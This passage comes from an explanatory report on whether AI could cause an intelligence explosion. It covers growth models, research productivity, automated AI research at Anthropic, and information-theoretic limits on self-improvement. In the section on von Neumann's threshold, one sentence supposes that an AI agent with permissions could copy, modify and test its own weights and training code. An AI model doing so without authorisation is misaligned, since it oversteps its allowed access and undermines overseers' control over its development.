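where C is 263 billion person-years and τ is 32 years. Far from 2030 the τ² hardly matters and the curve is a hyperbola. In 2030 the first term vanishes, which leaves a maximum of C/τ, or 8.23 billion people. He explains the cut-off by the human lifespan: population cannot keep changing faster and faster once the time it takes to grow is as short as a life.

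World population has already reached the maximum that Yakovenko's fit predicted for 2030. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) uses the United Nations' 2024 median figures, which put the population at about 8.23 billion in 2025. Yakovenko says that his fit applies to the World Bank's figures, which are slightly lower. Those stood at 8.06 billion in 2023, and at the current increase of about 70 million a year they would pass 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. By 2030 the total should be above 8.5 billion.

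The United Nations expects a population of 9.66 billion in 2050 and, as The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026) reports, a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084. Yakovenko points out that the UN has been lowering its forecasts and bringing the peak closer, and he says that a delay of a decade or two would not change his main findings. The symmetrical shape of his curve is harder to defend. The population would fall as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion by 2062, when it would be shrinking by about 1.6% a year, twice the rate at which deaths exceed births in Japan today. He chose the curve because it avoids infinity neatly and fits the data so far, but those data come almost entirely from before the peak, a weakness that Modis's bell curve shares.

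### Does population lead complexity?

Modis claims that population growth leads his complexity curve by 23 to 25 years. One comparison supports this claim. The number of people added each year peaked around 1990, at a little over 90 million, and his latest fit to the milestones puts the peak of complexity 25 years later, at about 2015.

The length of the lead depends on which peaks are compared. The percentage growth rate of the population peaked in 1968, 47 years before 2015. On Modis's 2002 curve, complexity itself peaked in about 1990, so the percentage rate would lead it by 22 years and the yearly increase in population would not lead it. The yearly increase also stayed near its peak for too long to date a lead to within two years, since the world kept adding more than 80 million people a year until the late 2010s.

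Any two curves with one peak each have some interval between their peaks, so to show that one drives the other, Modis would need to find the same interval at several earlier rises and falls. The 2015 peak is also partly a forecast. Kremer's model does not support a peak there either, because in it the pace of invention depends on total population, not on the number of people added each year, and the United Nations expects the population to rise for almost sixty more years.

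### From people to output

If technology now raises incomes instead of populations, the world's total output might keep accelerating. Roodman points out that economic growth has not slowed as much as population growth, partly because poorer countries such as China have been catching up. His essay models gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his model, the growth rate can rise with the size of the economy, as in the hyperbolic equation, but random shocks also push output up or down, and later growth builds on whatever level results. A century of good or bad luck can therefore move the singularity earlier or later, so the model gives a range of possible dates, with a median of 2047.

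Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, and that it could speed up or collapse. He does not believe that output will become infinite. If output were following a plain hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047, it would have grown by 3.6% in 2019 and by 4.8% in 2026. The world economy has instead been growing by about 3% a year, with no upward trend. Random shocks could explain the shortfall, but so could a break in the loop like the one that slowed population growth.

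In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in the economy. He reasoned that growth can keep accelerating if machines replace workers easily enough. As computing gets cheaper, firms would use more of it, and a growing share of the world's income would go to the owners of capital. Output would then grow faster, because firms can build machines much faster than the workforce can grow. If this had begun, it should be visible in economic statistics, for example as faster productivity growth or a rising share of income going to capital.

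Nordhaus ran seven such tests, mostly on data for the United States, and five were negative. Productivity growth, in particular, was not accelerating. In the two positive tests, capital's share of income was rising and information technology made up a growing part of the capital stock, but at those rates a singularity would still be about a century away. These results count against the view that decades of cheaper computing had already set off an economic singularity. His data predate the AI systems of the past few years, so they cannot show what those systems will do, but economists can repeat the tests as new figures come in.

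The writer Scott Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that AI could restore the feedback loop between wealth and ideas that falling fertility broke. He describes the singularity as cancelled in 1960, when growing wealth stopped producing a growing supply of people to have ideas. The Industrial Revolution had made up for some of this with machinery, but a steam engine cannot do research. If an AI system can, wealth could pay for more researchers directly, and their ideas would create more wealth, without any rise in the birth rate. A data centre also takes far less time to build than a scientist takes to grow up, so the limits of human biology that made the 1960 equation fail would no longer apply.

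Alexander labelled the post "very speculative" and credited most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano (SSC Podcast, 2019). The argument explains why an acceleration that ended in the 1960s might resume, which no fitted curve can do. It does not give a date, and it works only if the number of artificial researchers grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

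## Does research get harder as knowledge grows more complex, and can AI offset that?

Some writers doubt that artificial researchers can offset the rising difficulty of discovery, because they think knowledge grows more slowly as it accumulates. Unlike Modis, who appeals to entropy, they argue that researchers make the easy discoveries first, and that later ones take more people, more equipment and longer training.

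### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves used this argument against Kurzweil in a 2011 essay. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets it out step by step. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. That software must come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Science would have to speed up enormously to understand the brain well enough by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

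Allen and Greaves expected scientific progress to slow down rather than accelerate, and called the reason the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because each closer look reveals more variation among neurons.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen did not seem to have read the book he was criticising. More substantially, he argued that the brain's trillions of connections must come from a modest set of rules applied repeatedly, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and he estimated that about half of that describes the brain. In the terms used earlier, the brain's design has a low Kolmogorov complexity for something so intricate.

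But the genome builds a brain only inside a living cell, and the brain then needs years of experience, so the 25 million bytes omit some of the information needed to produce a working brain. A short description can also be very hard to find, even when we know that one exists.

Engineers took the third route and trained large networks on text without a detailed theory of the brain, so the slow pace of neuroscience did not hold them back. Allen and Greaves wrongly expected the slowdown to come from neuroscience, but their general point that research gets harder as knowledge grows more complex may still hold for AI research itself.

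### Tainter and Huebner

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter made a broader version of the argument in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). By complexity he means the number and variety of a society's parts, such as trades, offices and ranks. Societies add parts to solve problems, starting with solutions that take few resources and work well. Each further addition takes more resources and achieves less, until a society uses so much to maintain itself that one severe shock can make it collapse. Plunder paid for Rome's early conquests, for example, but later emperors had to tax farmers ever more heavily to hold the same territory.

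Tainter gives a reason why complexity might limit itself in a society, which the coffee cup example could not provide, but he doesn't say when that would happen. He also accepts that a new source of energy can support more complexity, as coal did, so diminishing returns can last for centuries without causing a collapse.

He later looked for the same pattern in research. With Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo, he found that US patents per inventor fell by more than a fifth between 1974 and 2005, while the average size of inventor teams grew by nearly half.

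The physicist Jonathan Huebner claimed in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) that innovation per person had been declining for much longer. He took more than 7,000 innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600.

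Much of this result comes from dividing by population. There were nearly five times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so a constant number of innovations a year would have looked like a fall of almost 80% in the rate per head. Huebner's rates imply about four innovations a year in 1600 and 45 in 2005. Since everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, as Kremer's model assumes, the total matters more for technological progress than the number per head. The rate per head partly reflects how productive people are at inventing, but it is also lowered by population growth since 1873, most of which took place in countries where few people had the chance to do research.

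Kurzweil called Huebner's list arbitrary. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to the milestones on Kurzweil's own charts. The futurist John Smart objected that more and more innovation happens inside machines, where historians are unlikely to notice it.

### Falling research productivity

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb avoided lists of inventions altogether. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they measured

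research productivity = growth rate of technology ÷ effective number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. It measures technology by something countable, such as the number of transistors on a chip.

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity known as Moore's law. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by almost 7% a year. It also fell in research on crop yields, in medicine and within individual companies. For the US economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold from the 1930s while growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell by a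 factor of 41.

Part of the fall may come from measuring progress in percentages. A team that raises a crop's yield by one tonne per hectare each decade achieves 50% growth when the yield is two tonnes and 10% when it is ten. Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity tends to rise by steady amounts rather than steady percentages.

Teresa Fort and colleagues question the explanation more directly in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They linked 46 years of patents to the US firms that filed them, and found that researchers had become more productive at patenting and that growth had weakened for reasons unrelated to patents. The first finding conflicts with the decline in patents per inventor, partly because the two studies count research effort differently. Patents are also a poor measure of ideas, since firms file some of them mainly to block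 competitors. The evidence from chips, which doesn't depend on patents, shows that Moore's law took far more researchers to sustain in 2014 than in 1971.

### When automated research runs away

Even if ideas are getting harder to find, research can still run away. Let A be the level of technology and L the amount of research effort, and suppose that

dA/dt = d × A^p × L^q,

where d is a constant. The exponent p says how existing technology affects the next discovery. If p is below 1, a fixed research staff produces slower and slower percentage growth. The exponent q says how much extra effort helps. If q is 0.5, for instance, it takes four times the effort to double the pace.

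Now suppose that AI does the research, and that better technology supplies more of it, so that L rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

dA/dt = d′ × A^(p+q),

where d′ is another constant. This is the general growth equation from the start of the report, with p + q as its exponent, so growth runs away only if the sum is above 1.

In the table, A starts at 1 and initially grows at 20% a year. For a sum of 1.2, A = (1 − 0.04t)^(−5), which becomes infinite when t is 25 years. For a sum of 1, A = e^(0.2t), and for 0.8, A = (1 + 0.04t)^5.

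| Year | p + q = 0.8 | p + q = 1 | p + q = 1.2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 20 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 24 | 28.9 | 122 | 9.8 million |
| 25 | 32.0 | 148 | infinite |

In the first column, growth slows from 20% to 10% a year over 25 years but never stops. By then, technology is 32 times better than at the start.

Past data can tell us something about the sum. If research effort has grown at a steady rate n and technology at a steady rate g, the equation requires (1 − p)g = qn, or

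q/(1 − p) = g/n.

Economists call this ratio the return to research. When p is below 1, the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when p + q does. Bloom and colleagues' estimates, which set q at 1, imply that each doubling of chip density needed only about 15% more researchers than the last, which gives a return of 5 and a p + q of 1.8. For the whole economy, each doubling of productivity needed more than eight times as many researchers as the last, which gives a return of about 0.3 and a p + q of −1.1.

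So chips passed the test even though chip research was becoming less productive. Chip density did not show runaway growth because doubling it did not double the number of chip researchers. If it had, it would easily have supplied the 15% increase in researchers needed for each doubling.

For AI software, the return seems to be near the dividing line. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, which covers both a quick slowdown and an explosion.

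### Computers, experiments and other bottlenecks

These calculations assume that AI can supply everything research needs. But AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and better algorithms do not increase the supply of computers. Suppose p is 0.2 and q is 1, with people or AI systems contributing 0.6 of q and computers for experiments contributing the other 0.4. If the supply of computers stays fixed, only 0.6 of q takes part in the loop. The sum then falls from 1.2 to 0.8, which moves research from the last column of the table to the first.

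The exponent on labour can also shrink as labour becomes plentiful. If a project takes six weeks of programming and four of waiting for experiments, infinitely fast programmers would cut it from ten weeks to four, a 2.5-fold speed-up. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, applies this reasoning to AI companies and estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The second figure is smaller because engineering is only one part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and progress also comes from more data and larger training runs.

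*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes several other ways the loop could weaken. Suppose that running a model involves two steps of equal cost and AI can improve only one. Making that step ten times cheaper lowers the total cost by 45%, and making it free lowers it by 50%. Growth can therefore speed up and then stall. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its speed.

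Some algorithms may help only in very large training runs. In an extreme case, capability would equal T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A measures algorithmic progress and T is the computing power used in training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million does nothing. Beyond that point, even perfect automated research could not increase capability without bigger computers.

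Money can loosen these limits, because a more capable model brings in more income, which can buy more computers and data for the next one. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. This loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software, because building data centres requires chips and power.

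According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about automated research. He argues that AI has quickly overtaken people wherever a computer can check the answers and the system can practise thousands of times, as in programming contests and mathematics, and that AI research is much the same. He also calculates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. But it would also need the results of its experiments 50 times sooner, unless it became much better at choosing which ones to run.

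### How much does AI speed up researchers?

Controlled trials have found smaller gains from AI than its users report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared how long experienced programmers took on tasks with and without AI. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with the AI of early 2025. In a later trial, AI cut the time by 18% for some of the same programmers and by 4% for new recruits. Both later results are uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain. They may also be too low, because the programmers and tasks that benefit most from AI were more likely to be missing from the trial.

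In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2. Respondents put the figure for March 2025 at 1.3. METR's first trial found that AI was slowing programmers down at about that time, which is a reason to distrust self-reports, although the two studies involved different people.

The most striking figures come from AI companies' own reports. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says its AI model, Claude, now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before early 2025. Anthropic also says each contributor now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, researchers must be getting more than twice as much done. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI can also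 make code longer without improving it.

Anthropic has also published a graph of Claude's role in its research and development. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam points out that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks in the graph, but completes none of them entirely on its own.

OpenAI reports that its typical researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to around $600 in late August (chart reproduced in Willison, 2026). This spending measures how much the researchers use AI, not how much they discover. OpenAI's data on results are less impressive. In a set of the company's own research tasks that Naam cites, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes.

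If a day's work required 32 such tasks to all succeed, the model would finish it without help less than 1% of the time. That estimate is too pessimistic for a system that can detect and fix its own mistakes, but it helps explain why people still supervise the work. Naam's comparison with benchmarks, where models handle much longer tasks, suggests that real research is harder to automate than test problems.

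### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues turned such figures into a test of whether AI progress can now sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, a score that combines many benchmarks. The loop has three links, and growth runs away if their product exceeds 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

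For the first link, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. For the third, past data suggest that making an algorithm 2.7 times as efficient raises the ECI by about 6.5 points. The second link must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or 0.15, meaning that a model one ECI point better must raise research effort by at least 15%.

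The second link is also the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If the gain in early 2025 was about zero, a fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high.

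They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it is getting stronger. This conclusion depends heavily on the first link. Their survey includes an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples, the return rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

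Naam is more sceptical, concluding that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' main figures, it would need to be less than twice as strong. The choice of productivity figure could explain much of the gap. If AI has multiplied researchers' output by 1.4 to 2, as METR's survey suggests, rather than by 4, the second link is only about 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

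The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. Noahpinion reports that they find each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that their model suggests ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. A runaway would still be possible if each improvement supplied enough extra research, as the example of chips shows. In a note on the paper with Cunningham, two of its authors wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities", according to METR (2026).

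The paper distinguishes this from an acceleration of the economy. AI might become much better at tasks a computer can check, including improving algorithms, but not at work that requires judgement or experience of the physical world. The loop would then run fast within AI research while output elsewhere grew little faster than before.

### Anthropic's pace in 2026

Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and found its conclusions poorly supported. METR also objected that the argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

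On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far, after its researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the pace was 1.9 times as fast (range 1.5 to 2.8).

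METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. People still ran the research, mostly using AI as an assistant. Much of the evidence came from unreleased models. METR's figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 reported in the card Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 because it includes these newer models.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that staff with access to the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal poll answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the 12-fold gain for individuals accompanied only a doubling of the company's pace, as one would expect if bottlenecks such as experiments slowed the work.

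The two figures also show how little we know about the exponent q. If AI alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.8 and research labour had really grown 12-fold, labour's exponent would be about 0.24. If labour had only doubled, it would be about 0.85. Adding a p of 0.2, as in the earlier example, gives a sum of 0.44 in the first case and 1.05 in the second. (This treats all of the progress as coming from better algorithms, which is too simple.)

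A doubled pace also does not by itself show that growth is running away. If the exponent on labour is 0.6 and p is 0.2, a one-time tripling of research labour by AI almost doubles the growth rate at first. But if labour then stays the same, the rate falls by 43% each time the technology doubles, so nearly all of the gain is gone after one doubling. To tell runaway growth from a one-off jump, one would have to see the pace keep rising over several generations of models without a faster rise in computing power.

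Acceleration can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. It also warns that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the study and had little confidence in the conclusion.

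The report still shifted opinion among forecasters. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) describes a new round of forecasts with shorter timelines, including those of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks there is a substantial chance, though below 50%, that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away. These forecasts rely on the same study, so their agreement is not independent evidence for it.

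Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to know by how much, and promised the company would publish its own analysis.

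Cunningham and colleagues list information AI companies could release that would help answer more of this question: how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. With the first two, researchers could estimate the return to research much better, and the third would help them measure how much research effort a better model adds.

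## Do information theory and computational hardness stop a system from improving itself?

Economic models allow automated research to produce runaway growth if the returns to research are high enough. Some computer scientists think mathematics rules this out whatever the returns, because a system can't learn anything new from its own output alone. They cite a theorem about information, a bound on the complexity of anything a program can print, and the existence of problems that no known method solves quickly. The mathematics is sound in each case, but the limits it sets are too narrow to rule out a singularity.

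### Processing cannot add information about the world

The mutual information of two quantities, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits that learning one of them reveals about the other. Suppose that Y depends on X, and that someone computes Z from Y without any other access to X. The data-processing inequality is then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

For example, suppose a camera photographs a fair coin, but the picture shows the wrong side one time in ten. The picture carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin, out of a possible 1. Sharpening the picture or passing it to a better program cannot raise that figure. If a second camera with the same error rate photographs the same coin and makes its mistakes independently, the two pictures together carry 0.74 bits.

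Language models depend on the world in a similar way. Events shape the text that people write, the text shapes the model, and the model's output may train a successor. Each stage can lose information about the world, but none can add any. A model whose training data end in 2025 cannot work out the score of a football match played in 2026.

However, the inequality limits only the total information available in the data, and people may have extracted very little of it so far. In 2017, Christopher Shallue and Andrew Vanderburg trained a neural network on measurements the Kepler space telescope had collected years earlier and found an eighth planet around the star Kepler-90. The network made some of the existing information about the star usable for the first time, without adding any.

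Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models As Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, illustrate the difference with a list of n digits, all zeros except for a single one in a random position. The whole list determines that position, so it holds log₂ n bits about it. A program with time to inspect only b of the digits learns, on average,

log₂ n − [(n − b)/n] log₂(n − b) bits.

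With 1,024 digits, the list contains 10 bits of information about the position. A program that inspects half the digits gains 5.5 bits on average, and one that inspects every digit gains all 10. The two programs have the same data and differ only in how much computation they do.

The inequality also doesn't limit how much mathematics a system can discover. A large number itself determines whether it is prime, so the answer has no uncertainty in Shannon's sense, although finding it may take a long computation. Many improvements to AI are of this kind. For example, a faster way to multiply matrices follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a system could find one without any new observations.

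### A program running alone

A bound based on Kolmogorov complexity covers mathematics too. Suppose that a program p runs for n steps without any input. Anyone who wants to reproduce its output needs only p, the number n, and an instruction to run p for n steps. Therefore

K(output) ≤ K(p) + log₂ n + a small overhead.

Aaronson and colleagues used the same reasoning to show that their non-interacting coffee cup never becomes complex. Even 10^30 steps add only about 100 bits, enough to store about a dozen letters.

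Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, applied this to self-improvement in *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs* (2010). If each version of a program writes the next, the first version and the number n are enough to reproduce the nth version. The nth version's Kolmogorov complexity can therefore exceed the first's by little more than log n. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy took this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

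Capability is different from Kolmogorov complexity. A long record of coin tosses has high Kolmogorov complexity but no capability. The rules of chess fit on a page, so a short program could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end, though it would take far too long to choose a move.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, shows how much a system can improve within the bound. It started with the rules of chess and random moves, played against itself, and within hours was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best conventional chess programs. If the computers ran deterministically, anyone with the training code, the starting value of the random-number generator and the number of training steps could have regenerated the final network exactly. In that case, its Kolmogorov complexity barely changed during training, even though its play went from random to superhuman.

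Under Mahoney's bound, a program sealed off from outside input can only guess at facts that its starting description leaves open, such as the boiling point of a new compound. But the bound applies only while the program stays sealed, and a single paragraph from outside can add more Kolmogorov complexity than a real machine could add through any amount of computation.

### Von Neumann's threshold

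The log n bound may seem to conflict with von Neumann's older idea about machines that build machines. In the late 1940s, he asked how an automaton could make another as complicated as itself. He concluded that there was a "critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative", meaning that each machine builds a simpler one. Above that size, machines could build successors more complicated than themselves, and the process could become explosive.

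Von Neumann's self-copying machine has a constructor and a tape that describes the constructor. The constructor reads the tape to build a new constructor, then copies the tape without interpreting it and passes the copy to the offspring. The tape therefore does not have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

There is no conflict, because by "complication" von Neumann meant the potential to do things, not the length of a description. He never defined it precisely or gave a figure for the critical size.

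Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a similar threshold for AI. They suggest that a language model could sustain its own improvement only if it could obtain and use a sufficiently complete description of itself, a capacity they call introspection. They construct a program that simulates itself, using a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene which guarantees that programs can work with their own source code. They think current models fall short because the models have only partial access to their own workings and can do a limited amount of computation at a time.

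Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the extension to language models is a hypothesis based on an analogy, and nobody has a single scale on which to mark the threshold. The threshold may also matter less than it appears to, because an AI agent with the right permissions can open the files that hold its weights and training code, change a copy, and test whether the copy performs better. It doesn't need to understand why the change worked. Natural selection improved animals for hundreds of millions of years before any of them understood genetics.

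### Hard problems

Many useful problems, such as planning the shortest delivery route or scheduling a factory, are NP-hard, meaning that they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that any method guaranteed to solve every case of such a problem must sometimes take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

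If the time doubles with each extra item, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more items in the same time. If designing a better AI were like this, a huge gain in computing power would bring only a tiny improvement, and the loop would soon stall. Blind search through all possible programs is this slow, like the chemist's random testing of RNA strands, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to check.

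However, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which engineers rarely meet. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that none was shorter, although there are more than 10^386,000 possible tours. The calculation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. A delivery company can get a route in minutes if it accepts one within a few per cent of the best.

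Machine learning has advanced despite computational hardness. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training even a network of three artificial neurons is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every possible set of data. Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of parameters by finding settings that work well enough rather than the best possible ones.

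Some problems do seem to be hard in typical cases. Modern encryption depends on this, and greater intelligence may not help much in breaking a well-designed cipher. But hardness would prevent an intelligence explosion only if designing better AI were more like breaking a cipher than planning a route, and progress so far suggests the opposite.

Zhang and colleagues prove a related limit from logic, that no procedure can decide, for every possible change to a program, whether the change would be an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already designed a way round this, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help, so it misses improvements that it cannot prove. Practical systems test changes instead of proving that they will help, so they sometimes accept a bad one.

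### Model collapse

A 2024 experiment provided concrete evidence for the worry about closed loops. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues took a small language model with 125 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue passages from those articles until its output formed a dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used its output to train another, and continued for nine generations.

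The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text, where a lower score means better prediction. Later generations, trained only on artificial text, scored 20 to 28 points higher. In one example, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval architecture by writing about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

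Rare things disappear first. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain bird, and that each generation learns from a sample of 1,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance that the first sample contains no mention of it, and a model trained to copy that sample will never bring the bird back. Zenil and colleagues calculate the average loss in a simple model. If diversity, V, is the chance that two random draws differ, then copying from a sample of N items leaves, on average,

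V(1 − 1/N).

With 1,000 items per generation, 37% of the diversity remains after 1,000 generations. Shumailov's team saw much faster deterioration, within nine generations, so most of the damage must have had other causes, such as each network's imperfect fit to its data.

Later work found that collapse depends mainly on whether the old data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that if each generation's output replaces all earlier data, the error in a simple statistical model grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the output is added to the earlier data instead, the error never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times its starting value. Their experiments with language models, image models and models of molecules showed the same contrast.

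Some later results are less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Elvis Dohmatob and others, who found that even a tiny share of artificial data can stop further data from improving a model. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Both findings concern artificial data that nobody has checked. AI companies can manage the risk of model collapse by keeping their original datasets and discarding bad output. But *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that when a model selects its own training data, its current abilities limit how well it can choose.

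### Why imitation is not improvement

In the first version of their paper, from January 2026, Zenil and colleagues used model collapse to argue generally against the singularity. They called the hope that an AI could keep improving by training on its own outputs "mathematically unsound" for current training methods. They claimed that a model would drift away from the truth unless outside data made up at least some fixed share of every generation's training. They also claimed that symbolic methods, which search for short programs that could have produced the data, could escape the data-processing inequality.

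The revised version withdraws both claims. The share of outside data can shrink towards zero without harm, provided it does not shrink too fast. A preference for short programs is still subject to the inequality, because it is the same whatever the world is like. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, a system with this preference would choose "even numbers" and predict 10. But the formula 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) fits the same four numbers and gives 34 as the next, and only another observation can show which is right.

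The argument that remains is simpler. Let Q be the distribution of a model's outputs, and train a successor, R, to predict them. The successor's average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the Shannon entropy of the old model's output and D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor differs from the old model. The successor cannot change H(Q), and D(Q‖R) is never negative and equals zero only when R = Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. If the old model believes that a fair coin lands heads 70% of the time, a perfect student will believe it too. Sampling errors may move the student to 69% or 71%, but nothing in the training favours the move towards the truth.

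Zenil and colleagues tested this with 48 hidden rules for generating strings of zeros and ones. A program saw the first eight bits of each string and then received one more bit in each of 14 rounds. In the closed version, the program supplied the extra bits itself from its current best guess at the rule. In the other two versions, it received true bits, either from random positions or from the positions where it was least certain.

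| Source of the extra bits | Accuracy on later bits | Rules identified |
|---|---:|---:|
| The program's own guesses | 54% | 2% |
| True bits, random positions | 99% | 88% |
| True bits, most uncertain positions | 100% | 100% |

Random guessing would give 50%. In all three versions, the rule the program chose matched every bit it had accepted, so a check for internal consistency could not have shown which version failed.

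Few developers train a model to copy itself exactly, however, and a small change to the loop can produce real gains. If a model gets a question with two possible answers right in 60% of independent attempts, the majority of 11 attempts will be right 75% of the time, so a successor trained on majority answers should do better. Jiaxin Huang and colleagues used this method in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) to raise a Google model's score on school mathematics problems from 74.4% to 82.1% without giving it any correct answers.

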